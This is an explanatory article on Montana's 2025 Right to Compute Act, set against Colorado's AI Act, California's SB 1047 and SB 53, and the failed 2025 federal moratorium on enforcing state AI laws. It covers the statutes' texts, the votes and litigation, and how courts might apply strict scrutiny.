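# Montana's Right to Compute Act in the 2025 debate over state AI laws and federal preemption

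## The state laws behind the patchwork argument: Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 1047

Montana's Right to Compute Act limits state and local government restrictions on the use of computers and AI. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, after a campaign by the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, and it was the first law of its kind in the United States. A month later, the US House of Representatives passed a proposed ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state and local AI laws. Both grew out of a dispute about what other states were doing. The two most ambitious state measures, Colorado's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), dated from 2024. Neither has ever bound a company, because Colorado's legislature replaced its act before the duties began and California's governor vetoed the bill.

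### Fifty legislatures and no general federal law

By the spring of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on AI. It had addressed one narrow harm in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it illegal to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. State legislatures were much more active, with nearly 700 AI-related bills in 2024, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). By late April 2025, the count for that year's sessions had reached 986 across all fifty states, according to *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

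These are counts of bills, most of which never become law, and "related to AI" is a broad category. Montana's legislators alone introduced 48 such bills in 2025, and by MultiState's count two of them had become law at that point. Much of what legislatures did pass was narrow, such as the laws on sexual deepfakes in 35 states. The same bulletin described the push for broader consumer-protection and safety laws as slowing down. The figure of 986 is therefore good evidence of legislators' interest in AI, but not of how many rules a company had to follow.

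Much of the debate over what Congress should do about this concerned preemption, the displacement of state or local law by the law of a higher level of government. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A state can usually do the same to its cities. Participants in the debate used "patchwork" to describe differing state AI laws that one company must obey at the same time, and supporters of preemption cited this patchwork as their main reason for wanting it. The governor who signed the Colorado act was among those who used the term early.

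### What Colorado enacted in 2024

Colorado's AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), regulates AI according to the decisions people use it for. A system is "high-risk" if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Spreadsheets and chatbots that answer questions are generally outside the definition unless someone uses them to make a consequential decision, such as who gets a loan.

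Colorado's AI Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people on the basis of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Its duties were due to start on February 1, 2026, and applied to developers, the organisations that build an AI system, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. They also had to give deployers documentation describing the kind of data used to train the system, its known limitations, how the developer had tested it for discrimination, and how to monitor it. If a developer learned that a system already in use had probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

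Deployers owed the same duty of care as developers but had more obligations overall. They needed a risk management programme, judged against a recognised standard such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a written impact assessment for each system, renewed at least once a year. They had to notify people before using the system to help make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time staff could skip the programme and the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions, but they still had to give the notices and meet the duty of care.

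Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which gave individuals no new right to sue. A company that followed the listed steps was presumed to have used reasonable care.

The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed it on May 17, 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he signed "with reservations" and asked for changes before the duties began. In a letter to legislators, quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*, he wrote that the act set up "a complex compliance regime". The Colorado Sun (2024) reported his broader concern that state rules applied "in a patchwork across the country" could hold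 back innovation and competition. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, quoted his call for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens".

That letter was useful to supporters of preemption because it came from a Democratic governor who, while signing the country's broadest AI law, asked Congress to make laws like it unnecessary. Polis later backed the moratorium as well, while Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it, according to *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, a post from the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

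### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Weiser, who was supposed to enforce the act, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, a remark that xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, later quoted against the state in court. Legislators tried twice to rewrite the act and failed both times (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). In the second attempt, a special session that August, several competing bills died and legislators only postponed the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). Polis signed the postponement on August 28 (Plural, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

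With the new date approaching, xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, due process, equal protection and the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. xAI mainly argued that the act would make developers give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. President Trump had already targeted the act in his executive order of December 2025, which named no other state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) points out.

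The Justice Department (2026) summarised the government's two objections in a press release. The first is that the act made companies guard against unintended differences in outcome between groups, which in the government's view pushes them to adjust their systems by race and sex. The second is that it exempted discrimination that serves "diversity". The act's text partly supports the first objection, since the definition covers differential impact as well as treatment, and a deployer can hardly check for impact without comparing results by group. But the definition covers only *unlawful* differences, which ties it to existing discrimination law. The exemption is also narrower than the press release suggests. It covers self-testing and the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants. No court has ruled on any of this, and Colorado has not yet had to answer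 the government's objections.

The court paused enforcement with the agreement of all three parties. Its April 27 order bars Weiser from beginning an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature enacted in the same session.

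The legislature quickly enacted a replacement. Senators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It repealed the 2024 provisions about six weeks before their effective date, so the original act will not take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) keeps the concept of consequential decisions, though it no longer includes legal services. It also keeps most of the disclosures to affected people but drops the duties to prevent discrimination.

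| | 2024 act (duties never began) | 2026 act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers, with an exemption for small ones | None |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes, including tests for discrimination | Yes: uses, training data categories, limitations, instructions |
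| Notice before the decision | Direct to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a bad outcome | Reasons, correction of data, human appeal if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, generally with 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

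The new act also settles who pays when a tool discriminates, which the old act left open. In a suit under existing discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's part in the discrimination. A contract that shifts one side's own liability onto the other is generally void.

Weiser's office must write rules for the explanations and the human review by January 1, 2027, and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). xAI's request for an injunction is due within 28 days after the rules become final, and the docket showed no such request as of November 16. The new act can therefore take effect on schedule in January while the state remains unable to enforce it. The case may end on its own, since the legislature has removed many of the provisions xAI objected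 to, as EPIC noted. In July 2026, two months after the old act's repeal, a new Trump administration proposal still singled it out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### California's SB 1047

Colorado was worried about the rejected loan applicant. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill in California was about mass casualties, and it regulated the building of AI models, whatever anyone later used them for. Its targets were frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time. (The Frontier Institute's name has no connection with the term.)

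The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A developer who adapted an existing covered model would have come under the bill if the further training cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but it could have adjusted the dollar thresholds only for inflation. Start-ups and university labs would rarely have come near either kind of threshold.

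The bill's "critical harms" were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight in ways that would be a crime if a person did them; and other harms of comparable gravity. Before training began, a developer needed three things in place:

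- security against theft and misuse of the model;
- a written safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, which the developer would publish in redacted form and send to the attorney general;
- the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy of the model under its control.

SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. This limit matters because critics of such rules often worry about open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

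SB 1047 would have required developers to test before release whether a covered model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

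The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 by suing for damages, court orders and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, so a catastrophe alone would not have put a developer in breach. It also would not have applied to the extent that federal law preempted it.

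The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom agreed that California should have safety standards but wanted them informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, as quoted by Brookings. His veto message objected above all to the bill's thresholds. He argued that a rule based on size and cost would miss smaller specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. It would also put strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Four months earlier, Colorado had enacted a law that came close to meeting this second objection by regulating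 AI according to such uses, though the state's governor regretted it.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill. It kept the 10^26 threshold, the published safety plan, the reporting of serious incidents, the protection for employees who report dangers, and the plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown capability, the yearly audit, the checks on cluster customers, and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety plan and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's would have risen with the cost of the model. California had dropped duties to prevent harm and kept duties to disclose, as Colorado would the following spring.

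### One hiring tool under several laws

SB 1047 would have affected a few very large developers. The patchwork complaint is more about ordinary business software, and hiring is the best-developed example. A vendor's software might rank job applicants for a customer that hires in New York City, Denver and Hartford.

In New York City, a 2021 law requires an audit of the tool. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool and let them ask for an alternative process. In Denver, the rules that apply from January 2027 require no audit, but the vendor must supply the documentation described above and give notice of every material update. The employer must post its notice, explain the tool's role within thirty days of rejecting an applicant, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. In Hartford, Connecticut's new AI law has since October 1,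 2026 required employers to state in their formal layoff notices whether AI was involved, as Mills reported. If the customer expands to California or Illinois, it will face further rules on AI in employment, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) counted as part of a general move from bias audits towards disclosure.

A hiring-tool vendor can comply with all of these rules at once by meeting the strictest requirement on each point, because none of them forbids what another requires. The R Street commentary's word "conflicting" therefore seems too strong for hiring tools. Colorado's 2024 act even let a deployer reuse an impact assessment from another jurisdiction if it was reasonably similar. The vendor does face overlapping paperwork with different triggers and deadlines, and the rules keep changing. A company that spent 2025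 preparing Colorado impact assessments for February 2026 had its deadline postponed to June, and then the requirement was dropped. These costs are mostly fixed, so they weigh more on a small vendor, which needs much the same legal advice for each new state as a large one but has fewer customers to spread the cost over.

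## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the Frontier Institute, January to April 2025

The Frontier Institute wanted to make rules like these harder to adopt in Montana. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* reports that Tanner Avery, who directed the institute's Center for New Frontiers, described the Right to Compute Act as partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills in other states the year before. "For us, the use of technology is an extension of fundamental rights," Avery said, and he argued that duties on developers and deployers could squeeze out start-ups and open-source models.

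### The institute and the sponsor

Kendall Cotton, a former adviser to Montana's insurance commissioner, founded the Frontier Institute in Helena in 2020 and still runs it. It campaigns for lower taxes, less regulation and school choice, and belongs to the State Policy Network, a national association of free-market think tanks. It does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch's *Frontier Institute*. Consumer Watchdog's *Frontier Institute*, a critic's profile, describes it as funded by the Koch network of conservative donors. The profile also quotes the institute's statement that it takes no state or federal money and does no contract research.

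Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings who sat on the institute's board, sponsored the bill, as Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reported. In 2023 he had sponsored SB 178, which MultiState calls the country's first "right-to-mine" law. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to process transactions and earn new coins, and the law protected them from "undue discrimination or requirements". The Right to Compute Act extended the idea from mining to nearly all uses of computers.

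Zolnikov supported some regulation of technology. He wrote Montana's 2023 consumer privacy law, and in 2025 he sponsored bills to tighten it and to require companies to get consent before collecting data from people's brains. The Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* quotes him as saying of AI, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way."

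The institute's allies give it most of the credit for the Act. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes light regulation of new technology, wrote that Montana passed it "thanks to the work of Tanner Avery and the team at Frontier Institute". Pluribus News independently reported that the bill "emerged from" the institute. The official record offers less evidence of the institute's role. It lists Zolnikov as the bill's requester and shows that the legislature assigned a drafter on September 23, 2024, six days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) lists committee hearings on January 30 and March 13 but no witnesses, so it does not show whether anyone from the institute testified.

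There is therefore good evidence that the institute helped originate and promote the bill, but it is unclear how much of the text its staff wrote. The sponsor was also a board member, so his work is hard to separate from the institute's. Adam Thierer, a long-standing advocate of a right to compute and a likely candidate for co-author, said he was not involved in writing the original bill, according to the R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

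Barkley and Chinault also wrote that the Act passed with "broad bipartisan support". That was true in the Senate, which voted 50 to 0. The House vote on March 28 was 61 to 38. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) shows that all 58 Republicans and three Democrats voted yes, while 38 Democrats voted no. A week earlier, all eight Democrats on the House Business and Labor Committee had supported the bill, so at least five of them changed their votes. The voting records do not include their reasons. Outside the legislature, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, called the right-to-compute idea "deeply out of touch" with polls showing that most people want rules for AI.

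### The enacted text

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Gianforte signed, is based on two rights in Article II of the state constitution: the right to acquire, possess and protect property, and freedom of expression. The legislature found that these rights "also embody" a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computers. The act's central provision therefore requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

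This is close to the wording of strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply to a law. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts mostly reserve this test for laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech, or that classify people by race. They use rational basis review for ordinary economic regulation, upholding a law if it has any conceivable link to a legitimate aim. Most AI rules would normally get rational basis review. Thierer told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators".

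The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It lists four examples:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from someone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
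- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, meaning unreasonable interference with the neighbours, such as constant noise.

The list is open, so a government can argue for other interests. The examples vary in breadth. The one on deepfakes covers the person who distributes the content, and gives little support to a rule against the company whose model produced it. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) criticised a similar Ohio bill for leaving out the limit to distributors. It also objected to the nuisance exception, because a hostile town could use it to impose new burdens on an existing data centre.

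"Computational resources" covers any tool or system, digital or analog, that helps to compute, store, transmit or use information, including hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks and cryptography. The definition is so broad that, read literally, it would include a filing cabinet. "Government actions" covers laws, ordinances, rules, permits, tests, conditions and other measures that restrict the common or intended use of these resources by their owner or the owner's guests.

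The Act restricts only state and local government, so an employer can still ban chatbots at work and a cloud provider can still refuse a customer. One clause provides that the Act does not preempt federal law, though no state law could. Another provides that it does not affect patents, copyrights or trade secrets.

The Act's central provision is ambiguous in a way that could matter in court. It describes restrictions on computing with the phrase "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read this as declaring that every such restriction infringes those rights, which fits the legislature's findings, where the test applies to "any restrictions". But a judge could also read it as a condition, and require a challenger to show first that the rule infringes one of the two constitutional rights. The Act would then add little, because a challenger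 who could show this would already have a constitutional claim.

### The shutdown duty that did not survive

The bill that the Montana Legislature first printed in January 2025 was tougher on government, and also on operators of infrastructure.

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Any interest of the highest order in protecting the public |
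| Fees | Listed among the government actions that the test covers | No longer listed |
| Duty when AI controls critical infrastructure | Be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time; have a fallback plan, test it and review it every year | Develop a reasonable risk management policy after deployment |
| AI systems under that duty | Any AI system | Only "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |

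The bill went through one round of amendment, in the Senate energy and technology committee on February 25. The amendment that replaced the shutdown duty, which is in the Montana Legislature's files, lists Zolnikov as the requester but includes no reason for the change.

Many accounts of the law still include the deleted shutdown requirement. Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, published after the signing, lists a mandatory shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews among the law's safeguards. It also describes the permitted government interests as limited to public safety or health. All three details match the January bill, so the article was probably based on that version or on a press release about it. The official short title adds to the confusion because it still refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".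 The section now in force, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only the risk management policy.

Even that duty is weak, because the operator must only consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The Act does not require the operator to file the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one. The duty applies only where a "critical" AI system controls one of the 22 kinds of critical infrastructure facility that state law recognises, which include power plants, dams, refineries and telecommunications networks.

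MultiState noted that the Act does not define the "consequential decision" that makes a system critical. The phrase is also central to Colorado's AI Act, where it means a decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar opportunity. If a Montana court borrowed that meaning, the duty would almost never apply, because software that controls a dam's gates, for example, does not make decisions of that kind. A court would probably look instead for a reading that gave the section some effect.

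### A hiring rule and a large-model rule under the test

Colorado's AI Act and SB 1047 were written to put duties on companies. Montana's Act puts one light duty on operators of infrastructure and otherwise requires government to justify its own rules. Barkley and Chinault count Colorado's Act and SB 1047 as infringements of the right to compute, but under Montana's text a restriction can still stand if the government justifies it.

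Suppose that Billings adopted an ordinance modelled on Colorado's 2024 act, but only for hiring, and an employer sued. The ordinance would require employers that use AI to screen applicants to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the software every year, tell applicants about it and explain rejections.

The court would first ask whether the ordinance restricts the use of computational resources. Hiring software clearly qualifies as a resource, and a yearly assessment is a condition on using it. It is less clear that the duty to tell applicants restricts use, since the employer can keep using the software as before. The city might then argue that the Act protects only lawful purposes and that discrimination is unlawful. That argument would be weak, because the ordinance also applies to employers that have never discriminated.

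So the city would have to name a compelling interest. Preventing discrimination is not among the Act's four examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and the US Supreme Court accepted this interest as compelling in 1984 in a case about a club that denied women full membership. Necessity would be harder to show, because the employer would point out that rejected applicants can already sue under existing discrimination law, which burdens only employers that break it. Billings would need evidence that these lawsuits are not enough, for instance that applicants rarely learn that software rejected them and so never sue. That evidence would be good support for requiring notices and explanations, but weaker support for making every employer pay for an annual assessment. The parts of the ordinance most likely to survive are therefore roughly those that Colorado kept when it rewrote its own act in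 2026.

Suppose a Montana agency with broad authority over public safety adopted a rule like SB 1047, requiring anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to write a safety protocol first, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The rule would plainly restrict a lawful use of computers, since it would set conditions on training and could forbid a release. The agency would have little trouble showing a compelling interest, because preventing mass deaths is as strong an interest as a government can have. The Act's preamble mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

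The agency would struggle to show that the rule was necessary and narrow. It would be regulating to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that a court would expect evidence about what such models can do. The computing threshold would be easy to challenge, for the reasons Newsom gave when he vetoed SB 1047. A developer could also propose less restrictive rules, such as the disclosure duties that California settled for in SB 53. The agency could reply that disclosure does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. If it had good evidence from testing those models, it might win on that point, at least for the shutdown and security requirements.

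In both cases, the Act changes who has to produce the evidence. Under rational basis review, the employer or developer would have to show that the rule had no conceivable justification, and would almost certainly lose.

### Whether the Act binds the legislature

Both examples involve a city or an agency, but Colorado's AI Act was a statute and SB 1047 would have been one. Montana's Act would be much more important if it also restrained the state's legislature. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas law school and is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, argues in *The Right to Compute* that it does. Under rational basis review, he writes, judges can uphold a law for reasons the legislature never considered, so legislators have little incentive to gather evidence. He expects courts in the other 49 states to treat AI laws this way. He reads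 Montana's Act as requiring legislators to identify a compelling aim, show that they considered less restrictive ways of achieving it, and support the restriction with evidence.

The Act's wording supports Frazier's position. "Government actions" includes "any law", and "government entity" includes the state and any branch of it. But the Act is an ordinary statute, which cannot bind a later legislature. If Montana's legislators passed a copy of Colorado's AI Act in 2027, they could exempt it from the Right to Compute Act in a single sentence, or declare in their findings that it met that Act's test. Even if they did neither, courts usually let a later, more specific statute prevail over an earlier, general one. The Right to Compute Act's own terms also leave a gap, because it protects only "lawful purposes" and the legislature decides what is lawful.

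The constitution can override a state statute. *416 Mont. 44*, a Montana Supreme Court decision, describes a 2022 trial court ruling that applied strict scrutiny to a state election law and struck part of it down because the law took absentee voting away from people who would turn 18 in the month before an election. The court could do so because the right to vote is in the constitution. The Act includes a legislative finding that Article II already protects computing in the same way. If Montana's courts agreed, the right would bind the legislature, but it would do so through the constitution, with or without the Act. If they disagreed, the finding could not add a new right to the constitution. At most, it can give judges a reason to read Article II generously.

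The Act has more force against agencies and local governments, which cannot repeal a state statute. A city that wants to restrict AI must meet the Act's test or persuade the legislature to change it. So must an agency using its own discretion, though an agency carrying out a specific order from the legislature can cite that order. The Act's place in the state code also suggests that it can be used against agencies. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) appears in a chapter called "State agency actions affecting private property", and that chapter applies to the Act. According to Counsel Stack's *Montana § 2-10-202*, the chapter has a section on suits to invalidate state agency action. The Act creates no separate right to sue, and because the chapter's title refers only to state agencies, it is uncertain whether someone challenging a city ordinance could rely on that section.

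Frazier's argument is stronger as a description of politics. A legislator who opposes an AI bill can cite the Act and ask the sponsor for evidence of necessity, and courts may read an unclear later statute narrowly to keep it consistent with the Act. But legislators can ignore the request. In the same session they passed bills on election deepfakes, fake intimate images and the use of people's likenesses, most of which fit the Act's listed interests fairly well. The Act's supporters evidently did not think it had settled the question either. In November 2025, seven months after the signing, the Abundance Institute's *AI* (2025), a slide presentation for Montana lawmakers, still listed Colorado's AI Act among the state policies "not to follow".

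Unlike the Act, a constitutional amendment would have bound Montana's legislature. Representative Keith Ammon proposed such an amendment in New Hampshire the same winter, but the state's House killed it.

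## The proposed federal moratorium and where Montana's law and its backers stood, May to September 2025

On May 22, 2025, five weeks after Gianforte signed the Right to Compute Act, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped all fifty states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

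### The House text and its exceptions

Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Automated decision systems included any process based on statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision, a definition that ordinary credit scoring would fit. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), from Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out that states could still have passed AI laws. They would have had little reason to do so, however, because they could not have enforced them.

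The text had two exceptions. One spared any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty. The other spared laws that help AI spread, on three conditions:

- the law's "primary purpose and effect" is to clear away legal obstacles to AI, to make AI easier to deploy or run, or to streamline procedures such as permitting so that people adopt it more easily;
- it puts no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a general law treats comparable systems without AI in the same way;
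- any fee is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The word "and" joins these conditions, so a law had to meet all of them. Some summaries, including MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* (2025), presented them as separate exceptions. The difference matters for general laws such as a ban on hiring discrimination, which does not exist to help AI and so fails the first condition. Such a law would have survived only if courts accepted that it regulates employers and not AI. They might well have accepted this, because they presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it clearly says so. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* expected that this presumption could limit an ambiguous moratorium to laws directly about AI. Colorado's AI Act was directly about AI and would have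 been unenforceable.

### Broadband money

Republican leaders put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to advance. But the Senate's Byrd Rule requires each provision in a budget bill to be mainly about spending or revenue. The House had paired its ban with $500 million for AI in the Commerce Department, and supporters argued that state rules would interfere with that spending. Several senators doubted that this would satisfy the rule, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

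On June 5, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, proposed replacing the outright ban with a condition on federal money. A state that enforced AI rules would lose access to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which had about $42 billion for building internet connections. Later that month, Cruz renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and said it now affected only $500 million in new broadband funds. Split equally, that would be about $10 million per state, compared with about $850 million from the whole program. Many states might have given up the smaller sum to keep their AI laws.

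Cantwell said that the full $42 billion was still at risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) put the disputed sum at $40 billion. The provision's wording supported Cantwell. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, that one clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, and did not limit this to the new money. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore lose its earlier award as well. Even a state that refused the new money would have to accept the moratorium to recover its older funds if the department withdrew them for another reason, such as poor performance.

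Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably sue to enforce the moratorium themselves, since courts had allowed such suits under the similarly worded Airline Deregulation Act. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that this created a new procedural problem, because a private company's right to sue is not a condition of a grant between the federal government and a state and so arguably broke the Byrd Rule.

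### The five-year compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium because her state had recently passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on online child safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses.

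Even an exempt law could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". Axios (2025) reported that this phrase was the main target of the criticism that followed. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws they were written for. The developer of a voice-cloning tool could argue that a rule against cloning singers' voices puts a disproportionate burden on its product, and Tennessee would have to litigate the point. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it merely named some general laws that the moratorium would have spared anyway.

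This burden clause was the part of the moratorium closest to Montana's approach, because it would have judged some AI laws by how much they burdened the technology. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked the states'.

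Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and others that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because the 99 included Cruz, who had spent a month trying to save the provision. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warned against treating the vote as a count of senators opposed to the idea, and noted that Cruz had already promised to reintroduce it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, said he would keep working for preemption.

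### What would have happened to Montana's laws

The Right to Compute Act's limit on government would probably have survived the House text. It restrains public bodies, so it is hard to describe as a law regulating AI, and if a court did describe it as one, the exception for removing legal impediments seems to fit. But that exception applies to a "law or regulation" that meets all three conditions, whereas the one for criminal penalties applies to "any provision" of a law. A court that gave weight to this difference would have judged the Act as a whole, including its duty on operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to write a risk management policy. That duty could have disqualified the Act from the exception, and the limit on government would then have depended on the argument that it does not regulate AI.

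The House text would probably have made the Act's risk management duty unenforceable, because the duty is a state requirement to document the use of an AI system and carries no criminal penalty. The Act accepts a plan that an operator has written to meet federal requirements, but this would not have exempted the duty, since the House text exempted only requirements that federal law itself imposes. Little would have changed in practice, because the Act gives the state no penalty to enforce.

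Gianforte signed House Bill 178 on May 5, 2025, though some reports misnumber it as HB 179. *HB 178* (Montana Legislature, 2025) forbids state and local government to use AI to manipulate people, to classify them in ways that cause unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact, or to watch public spaces, with exceptions such as finding a missing or wanted person. Agencies must tell the public when an interface uses AI and when they publish AI-generated material that no responsible official has reviewed. If an AI recommendation could affect someone's rights, an official must review it and be able to reject it.

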